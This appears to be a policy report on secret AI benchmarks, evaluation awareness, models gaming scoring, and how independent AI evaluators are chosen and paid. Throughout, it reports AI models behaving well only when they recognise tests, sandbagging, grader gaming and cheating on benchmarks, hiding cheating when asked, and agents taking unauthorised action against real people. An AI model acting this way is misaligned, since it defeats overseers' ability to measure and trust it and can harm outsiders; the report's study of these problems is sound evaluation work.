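When a test's questions are private, a reader who has only the score cannot tell whether a model got questions wrong or the official answers did. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that also sells training data to AI developers, built with a US government centre for testing AI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive explains that the company withheld the data to prevent overfitting. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The remaining third may be too hard for them, or some of the official answers may be wrong, although widespread errors are less likely because reviewers with doctoral-level expertise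 checked the questions.

A test may also be sound but too narrow. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that AILuminate covers only its listed hazards, uses single artificial prompts instead of long conversations with real people, and grades models relative to others available at the time. A good grade therefore does not mean a model is free of risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when someone tried to get around its safety training. Running the ordinary prompts in an enclave would not have exposed that weakness.

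For AI agents, the scoring program can be the weak point. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents with tools may find loopholes that let them score highly without doing the task, so evaluators must design tasks and scoring to resist this. Even a developer that has never seen the questions may have trained a model that is good at finding loopholes. A well-designed test may still not predict behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

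Critics can fairly question scores from tests that only the evaluators may read. Evaluators can partly answer them by publishing a random sample of the questions. A small sample can be enough to reveal faults if they are common. The table gives the chance that a random sample from a large test includes at least one faulty question.

| Share of questions that are faulty | Sample of 20 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 |
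|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If about 30% of a secret test's questions were broken, as OpenAI estimated for the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a published sample of 20 would almost certainly include some of them. The evaluator should then stop counting those 20 questions, but it could keep using the rest. The sample has to be random, because an evaluator that picks its best 20 questions could make a flawed test look good. Readers also have to recognise the faults, which is difficult if a question requires rare expertise.

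Evaluators can also publish questions once they stop using them. Before a test, they can publish a hash of the question file, which does not reveal the questions. When they later release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the evaluators used these questions. If they also release the models' answers, outsiders can find faulty items and recalculate the old scores.

The drawback is that a company may have released its model long before anyone discovers that the test was faulty. Some material also has to stay secret. For example, an evaluator might safely publish a retired prompt about making a nerve agent, but not a correct answer to it.

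The remaining option is to show the live test to a few outsiders who promise to keep it confidential. MLCommons' *Resources* lists a reliability analysis of AILuminate by the UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation. Its researchers worked with participant observers in MLCommons' own working group to develop a way to rate how reliable benchmarks are, and are now extending it to other benchmarks. Such a review can assess how an organisation runs its test, but only someone who reads the prompts and the graded answers can find a misleading prompt or a wrong grade.

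Every additional reader could leak the prompts. MLCommons commissioned its prompts under strict confidentiality agreements and did not share them widely, even with the working groups that defined the hazards. This helped protect the prompts, but it also meant that few people could notice a mistake. Three reviewers who each read a random 100 prompts, with the answers and grades, would add little risk. If none of the 300 prompts had a fault, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the whole test was faulty. The reviewers could publish the number and kinds of faults they found without quoting any prompts.

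Evaluators can disclose much about a test besides its questions without weakening it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving enough information for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. For a secret test, that could include who wrote and reviewed the questions, how many there were, how the evaluator graded the answers, which version of the model it tested, and which companies had already received any of the questions. If Epoch AI had been free to disclose in December 2024 which companies had received questions, readers could have taken that into account when judging o3's score.

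## Does secrecy help if the model recognises the test?

A secure enclave can hide a test's questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them. If it can tell that a prompt comes from a test, it may respond differently than it would to a customer. The score is then misleading even though no question has leaked. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

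Developers can accidentally teach a model to recognise tests. Suppose the chatbot team never sees the assurance prompts but writes thousands of its own training exercises, which give the model a chance to commit fraud and reward it for refusing. The assurance testers separately write similar secret prompts, because both groups have read the same research. Those prompts cannot show whether the model has learned not to commit fraud or only to behave well in stories like these.

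A longer test doesn't help. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but recognises 80% of test prompts and always behaves well on those. It will misbehave on only 1% of the test prompts. Going from 1,000 secret prompts to 100,000 would measure that 1% more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the real rate of 5%.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately underperform.

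### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read what it writes while it works. In early 2025 Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* reported that the model sometimes wrote that a scenario seemed like a test of ethics. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive scheming, saw such remarks in up to a third of some runs. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic found the rate for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during training.

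In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, a hospital system was about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. The model called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour would be. It decided to alert someone rather than intervene itself. That may have been the right choice, but the result is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real hospital.

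Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also ask models directly. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

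These scores depend on details of the method. Questions that worked well for one model worked badly for another, and using one fixed set for all of them could lower a score by up to 0.08. The ratings also depended on which model had produced the real conversation. All the models tested rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. Such differences explained about 11% of the variation in ratings and could change which model appeared most aware. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

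Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 compares several methods on simulated scenarios in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. One measures how closely the model's activity resembles its activity on prompts about testing. Another uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns internal activity into a written description, sometimes with invented details. Anthropic also asked the model afterwards how likely the scenario was to have been a test, and counted its unprompted remarks about being tested.

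All these measures rose when a scenario was more suspicious, so they probably capture something real. But they agreed only weakly on which transcripts (records of everything the model wrote and did) showed awareness. Anthropic suggests that there may be several kinds of awareness, or that some of the measures are poor.

A fall in one measure is weak evidence that a model has become less aware of being tested. If a developer trained a model to stop mentioning tests, the count of such remarks would fall even if the model recognised just as many tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned testing less than Opus 4.5 did, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that two of Anthropic's measures for that model pointed in opposite directions. Anthropic reported that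 the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an independent evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### What happens when researchers suppress it

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's researchers check this by identifying a pattern of internal activity associated with testing, weakening that pattern while the model works, and seeing whether the model behaves worse.

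Weakening these patterns in Sonnet 4.5 moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a smaller effect. In simulated audits, the model misbehaved modestly more often, but in the same mildly concerning ways as before. Weakening random patterns had a similar but smaller effect, so some of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself. In separate tests, weakening the patterns made no difference to sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, but blackmail became slightly more common.

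Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.5 was hiding knowledge of biology. Suppressing its awareness of being tested did not significantly change its scores on questions about laboratory work, which is some evidence that it was not hiding what it knew.

Newer models gave broadly similar results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without it. Anthropic tried three patterns on Mythos 5, and only one clearly reduced remarks about testing while increasing misbehaviour. The model became more willing to accept permission it could not verify and to skip required approvals. It often still identified the problem in its written reasoning but went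 ahead.

These experiments give only limited reassurance about extreme misbehaviour. If weakening a pattern changes nothing, awareness may not affect behaviour, or the researchers may have weakened the wrong pattern. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the AI models judging the results come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions.

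Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview recognised the test in about 29% of the audit transcripts, so the model's behaviour in the other 71% should be more reliable evidence. Suppose testers saw misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, none of it among the 29%. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in both groups without recognising the test, the true rate would be 1.4%. If recognising the test had prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 29%, the true rate would be 30%.

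The lower figure is more plausible because suppression usually changes little. But the two groups probably differ. Mythos 5 showed more awareness when scenarios were more suspicious, such as when it found instructions for escaping from its test environment. If Mythos Preview did too, the reliable 71% would contain fewer of the situations that worry testers most.

### Where the awareness comes from

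Anthropic suspected that parts of its own training had made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of tests, so it removed those kinds of material when it trained Opus 4.5. In particular, it did not train Opus 4.5 on anything resembling the "honeypots" it uses in its tests, which are scenarios that deliberately give the model a chance to do something seriously wrong. The training instead included ordinary requests from users for whom an unethical solution would be convenient.

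An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training the rate had risen to about the same level. Anthropic's best guess is that the rate rose because it had taught the model to think carefully about why a user might be asking something, and one possible reason is that the user is testing the model. Training meant to improve the model's judgement may therefore have made the model harder to test.

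Anthropic still considers the change partly successful, because suppressing test awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments used somewhat different tests and patterns, and the models differed in many other ways. Removing safety exercises cannot solve the whole problem either. Li and colleagues cite a study in which, after training aimed only at improving its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be assessed.

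A model can also learn what graders like. While training a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found growing internal signs that the model expected a grader, mainly in coding exercises where another AI model judged its conduct. Usually the model seemed only to expect a grade, but sometimes it seemed to be trying to please the grader. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model less often drew attention to minor decisions, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it had followed instructions, and its training rewards fell.

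The signs were much rarer in real coding sessions at Anthropic. The habits they encouraged were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no evidence of serious harm to the model's alignment. But an assurance test can reward the same habits if its grader has similar preferences, even with new prompts.

### How models exploit the scoring

An agent may find a way to score well without doing the task, even if nobody has seen the questions before. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an extreme case, in which it seems OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

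The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its old test records for cheating. CAISI counts as cheating any case where a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, even if the model breaks no stated rule and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

CAISI describes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer during the test, for example by looking up an online explanation of a competition problem. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen with a task published after the model's release. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the problem. For example, some models were supposed to stop a server from responding by exploiting a particular software flaw, but they overloaded it with data instead.

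Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's tests. On Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of attempts succeeded by cheating. The two kinds of cheating together accounted for about 0.3% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming accounted for 4.8% on an internal test of known software flaws. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

The effect can be larger elsewhere. CAISI's *Background* reports that when Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosted many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program that scored about 100% on six agent benchmarks without solving a single task. A high score on those tests therefore does not by itself prove any ability, although the program does not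 show that ordinary models get their scores this way.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempted as well as successful cheating in hacking challenges. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

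It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with ability and thinks the details of training matter more. But CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Both results may be right, because capable models have less reason to cheat on tasks they can solve.

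### Comparing visible tests with hidden ones

A coding agent can often run a set of automatic checks while it works. If its program passes those checks but fails others the agent has never seen, the score on the visible checks overstates how well the program works.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written description and visible checks that tested one feature at a time. Hidden checks tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible checks might test sorting records into groups and joining two tables separately, while a hidden check would require both at once. The description told the agents to expect such combinations.

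Every model passed nearly all the visible checks, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden checks, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gap tended to grow with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

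More time did not reliably close the gap. Further rounds sometimes produced better programs, but also gave the agents more chances to fix individual visible failures without making the parts work together. Keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex, but not for another agent, OpenCode.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score at the expense of the real goal, but that label is probably too broad. An honest programmer who couldn't make the features work together would show the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps, so lack of skill probably explains some of it. Whatever the cause, the visible score was a poor guide to whether the program worked. The hidden checks revealed this partly because they tested something different from the visible ones. More single-feature checks might have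 missed most of the failures, however well hidden they were.

A related problem is that a model can get a perfect result on a test for cheating and still cheat on other tasks, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.5. Anthropic tested the model on coding problems where earlier models had often tailored their answers to the visible checks. Opus 4.1 passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones on 7% of the problems, while Opus 4.5 never did. But these problems came from the same pool as Anthropic's training tasks. On a separate set of impossible tasks, Opus 4.5 cheated 55% of the time with minimal instructions and 35% of the time when told not to. The two sets are not directly comparable, because an impossible task cannot be passed honestly.

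### Which remedies protect the score?

A remedy can protect the test's items, the meaning of its score, or both.

| Remedy | Effect on the items | Effect on the meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Stops the model from sending them elsewhere | Stops it from looking up answers |
| Review of transcripts | Exposes them to more readers | Catches cheating that reviewers recognise |
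| Removing test-like training material | Helps only if the material contains copies of them | May make the model less likely to recognise tests |
| Tests drawn from real use | None | Makes tests harder to recognise |

Blocking the internet is the simplest of these, but it can make a test unrealistic. Someone who tests software for flaws normally uses online manuals, and a model without them may look less capable than it is. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it now runs coding tests fully offline but allows approved websites and software downloads in cybersecurity tests. A model can still cheat offline if the answer is somewhere in the test environment, and CAISI once left an answer in a settings file by mistake.

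Open access can also endanger people outside the test. AISI allowed it in some cybersecurity tests to find out what models could really do. In July 2026 it discovered that agents in one of these tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, as it discussed in its August 2026 risk report.

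Reviewing transcripts can catch cheating that doesn't show in a score. CAISI uses several AI reviewers, gives them the intended solution and examples of cheating, and has people check what the reviewers flag. Anthropic improved its own review of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found three more improper solutions, which lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, the review flagged 11 answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, so a model that cheats on a question may have been able to answer it without cheating.

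Reviewers cannot rely on the model's own account. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but it acknowledges that better models may be harder to catch. Review also takes time, which evaluators may not have just before a release.

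Outsiders need to see some of the transcripts to check a review, but transcripts reveal the questions. CAISI suggests sharing a representative sample and keeping the rest private. It also recommends stating the rules clearly and adding scoring checks that the agent cannot see. These measures cannot show whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Removing test-like training material addresses that problem more directly. It also preserves the difference between using a test to select models and training against it. But the developer gives up exercises that might have improved the model's behaviour, and the experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that test awareness can return from other sources. Developers can at least record which training exercises resemble their tests, so that the people deciding on release know which results to trust less.

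Tests drawn from real use are probably the most promising way to make recognition harder. For Mythos 5, Anthropic built some audit scenarios from real coding sessions inside the company. The model showed less awareness of being tested in these than in invented scenarios, even those that ran in a real coding environment. On the measure based on patterns of internal activity, they scored about the same as real sessions, but the written descriptions of that activity and the model's own answers still showed clearly more suspicion than in real sessions.

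The assurance team has to set some of these sessions aside before developers see them, as with any prompts from a company's own product. Using conversations from another company's model instead can leave traces of that model. Li and colleagues replaced the last part of such conversations with replies from the model under test, going back as many as nine messages, but the original model still influenced the ratings.

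Some dangers may be impossible to test without making the model suspicious. A request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material looks strange however realistic the rest of the scenario is. The test may still be a good guide to the model's behaviour if a real request would make it equally suspicious, but it could be badly misleading if the model would take a real request at face value. Anthropic cannot yet tell how the model would react, because it has no reliable source of comparable real situations.

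## What do law and older testing regimes require?

American weapons buyers, the US standards agency NIST and car regulators had to decide how far to separate testers from builders long before AI companies did. The car regulators' test failed for years because some engines could detect when they were being tested, much as AI models now do.

### Weapons testing in the United States

The US military divides its testing much as Google DeepMind does. During developmental testing, the contractor building a weapon and the military office buying it look for faults and repair them. Operational testing, which *10 USC 139* defines as a field test under realistic combat conditions, comes later and informs the decision to buy in quantity. Ordinary troops use the equipment, rather than the contractor's engineers.

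Since 1983, Congress has required a separate Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee these later tests. The president chooses a civilian without regard to party, and the Senate must agree. The president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US law, the director may advise on developmental testing but not run it. The armed services must still hand over their test results and records and let the director's observers attend tests, so the director can learn much of what the developers know without taking part in development.

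A contractor's employees may not take part in the operational test of a major system the contractor built, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. The director may hire such a contractor to advise on the test only after finding in writing that it has taken enough steps to be impartial. Under *10 USC 2399*, an older numbering of these rules, the director also decides how many units of a major system the military must buy for testing, so a programme office cannot save money by running a test too small to reveal much.

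The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon from going beyond a small first production run until its initial operational testing is complete. The Defense Department can still buy a weapon that did badly, but its director of operational testing reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. Congress will therefore know about a bad result, whereas outsiders may never learn that an AI company's managers overruled a test.

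Legal independence does not guarantee that the office has enough people. The law entitles the director to enough staff to do the job but does not set a number. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The armed services still have their own operational testers, so testing continues, but fewer people outside the services now check the plans and results.

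### Face recognition: the software goes to the tester

NIST keeps its face recognition tests secret by running developers' software on its own computers. Companies submit compiled programs, which run without revealing their source code. NIST tests them on large collections of government photographs, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, which developers never see. The rules forbid programs to save or send data outside the test. If NIST catches a program doing so, it can stop testing the company's products and publish what happened.

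NIST charges no fee, sells no competing product, and publishes scores under the developers' names. It has limited each developer to one submission every four months in its test of matching one photograph to another. The earlier formula for reused tests shows how much such a limit can help. Suppose a test has a million independent items and a developer receives an exact score three times a year. After ten years, or 30 scores, the worst-case margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. It would be about 16 points if the developer received a score every day.

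NIST publicly describes the types of photograph it uses, so developers can still specialise in visa pictures and mugshots. The method also requires developers to hand over their product, which leading AI companies are rarely willing to do without something like a secure enclave.

### Car emissions: a test the engine could recognise

For decades regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule made results comparable, but it also made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to check the speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. When these matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times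 the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this in 2014 by driving three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within it, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the other results. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

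The software could still have detected the rollers if the schedule of speeds had been secret. The European Union added a road test, which new types of car have had to pass since September 2017. At first, regulators allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car. In 2020 they reduced this to 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams. Traffic and weather differ on every drive, so a manufacturer cannot tune a car to one exact sequence. But the rules still set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car that meets the limit within those ranges can exceed it outside them.

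European manufacturers also chose and paid the laboratories that tested their cars, and could choose which country's authority to ask for approval. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each faulty one. Such checks would be at least as useful for AI, because an AI developer may report a misleading score in good faith, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did.

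### What European law asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta declined to sign it when it came out in July 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026.

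Developers that sign the Code must evaluate their models themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate them. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

The second exemption is open to Goodhart's law because the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. Suppose a compliant model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a new model that could score 60% with good tools scores only 41% with poor ones. The new model's developer could then argue that the two models are about equally safe and that the new one needs no outside testing, even though an outside evaluator would be most valuable in this case.

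Another part of the Code makes this harder. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises its rules on elicitation, meaning the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against deception by the model, and match the resources someone misusing it could have. They might, for example, give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. A company that gave its model one attempt and no tools would probably break these rules.

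But much depends on what counts as state of the art. The Code also asks for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the term and experts have not agreed on a definition. The Code's safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) also lets developers use a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out a severe risk conclusively. Outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the Code does not explain what that means in practice.

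The developer appoints the evaluator under this system. Requiring an outsider to run a test also does not determine who has access to the questions. An evaluator with its own secret prompts would fit the requirement well, but one using prompts the developer already knew might also satisfy it.

### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*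 reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed that each will form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They will have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

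Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An auditor could ask the model no new questions and still confirm that the company had run all its tests on time. Such an audit would be useful, since the auditor could notice that developers had seen the assurance prompts or that managers had moved a pass mark after a bad result, but it would not replace a hidden test.

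Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree terms with it. The accord's four commitments do not cover who pays, who may publish the findings, or whether the auditor can also help improve the model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce,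 according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms the evaluators eventually received differ a good deal.

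| Evaluator | Task | What the company may keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | Narrow categories of information, though METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Potentially all of it, because Anthropic must approve publication |
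| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff that OpenAI will not formally confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Confidential information, and all results for models used only inside the company |

Transluce's restriction on internal models matters because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone other than the managers responsible will see them. Transluce will also report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers can at least tell where its evidence is limited.

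OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that assessors may speak freely only to approved staff. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers all four organisations good choices but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

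These evaluators mostly examine the company's tests and records, so the company still holds most of the test items. Transluce may run some of its own evaluations, but OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure, so Transluce would have to trust OpenAI not to read or keep any secret prompts. But embedded evaluators can learn things that they could not learn from a hidden test. Apollo will see selected training data and records of changes made during training. It could look for training exercises that closely resemble the company's tests, or for a long series of earlier model versions that failed them.

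### Who picks and pays the tester?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company calls the parallel imperfect. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its regulator, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there. It has good reason to screen them for security risks, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much.

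A company that can choose its evaluator may be able to get the result it wants by trying several. Suppose a model is unsafe, but any one evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If the company quietly tries four evaluators whose errors are independent, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one will pass the model. A reader who sees only the favourable report cannot know about the others, just as readers of Chatbot Arena could not see Meta's unpublished variants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and recommends that auditors disclose all financial ties.

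In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is hard to reconcile with this principle. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation work and that Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither exists yet.

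Transluce avoids the problem for now by taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace. But free work depends on donors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help start. An evaluator paid from such a fund would have less to fear from annoying one company, but could still suffer for annoying all of them unless people outside the industry decided who got the money. NIST avoids both problems by using public money, although the cuts at the Pentagon's test office show that governments can also weaken a tester through its budget.

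### Should a tester also help to improve the model?

Goodfire's work at OpenAI combines both roles. Its researchers will study the insides of models to help monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for the findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to certify a model it had helped repair.

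Advocates of a strict ban can point to the problem of evaluators testing repairs they recommended. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model leaves failed steps out of its reports, and recommends a change in training. If the same evaluator tests the new version, it will tend to look for the fault it already knows, using the methods that guided the repair. A bad result would also mean admitting that its advice had failed. Even an honest evaluator's second result would be less independent, like any score on a reused test.

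An evaluator that also advises developers on improving their models could easily earn more from the advice than from testing, and a harsh report might lose it that business. US law already restricts this combination of roles in accounting. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, Congress in 2002 barred accounting firms from designing financial information systems for the public companies they audit. The limits on weapons contractors serve a similar purpose.

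Opponents of a ban point out that few organisations can test the most advanced models well. Brundage and colleagues list growing the field quickly without losing quality among its most urgent challenges. If every organisation had to choose permanently between helping developers and checking them, either job might go to less capable people. People who have worked on training also know where faults are likely to be missed. A tester who finds a serious danger has to tell someone who can fix it. Even the Pentagon's director must quickly report safety problems to the weapons programme's manager, and may advise on developmental tests.

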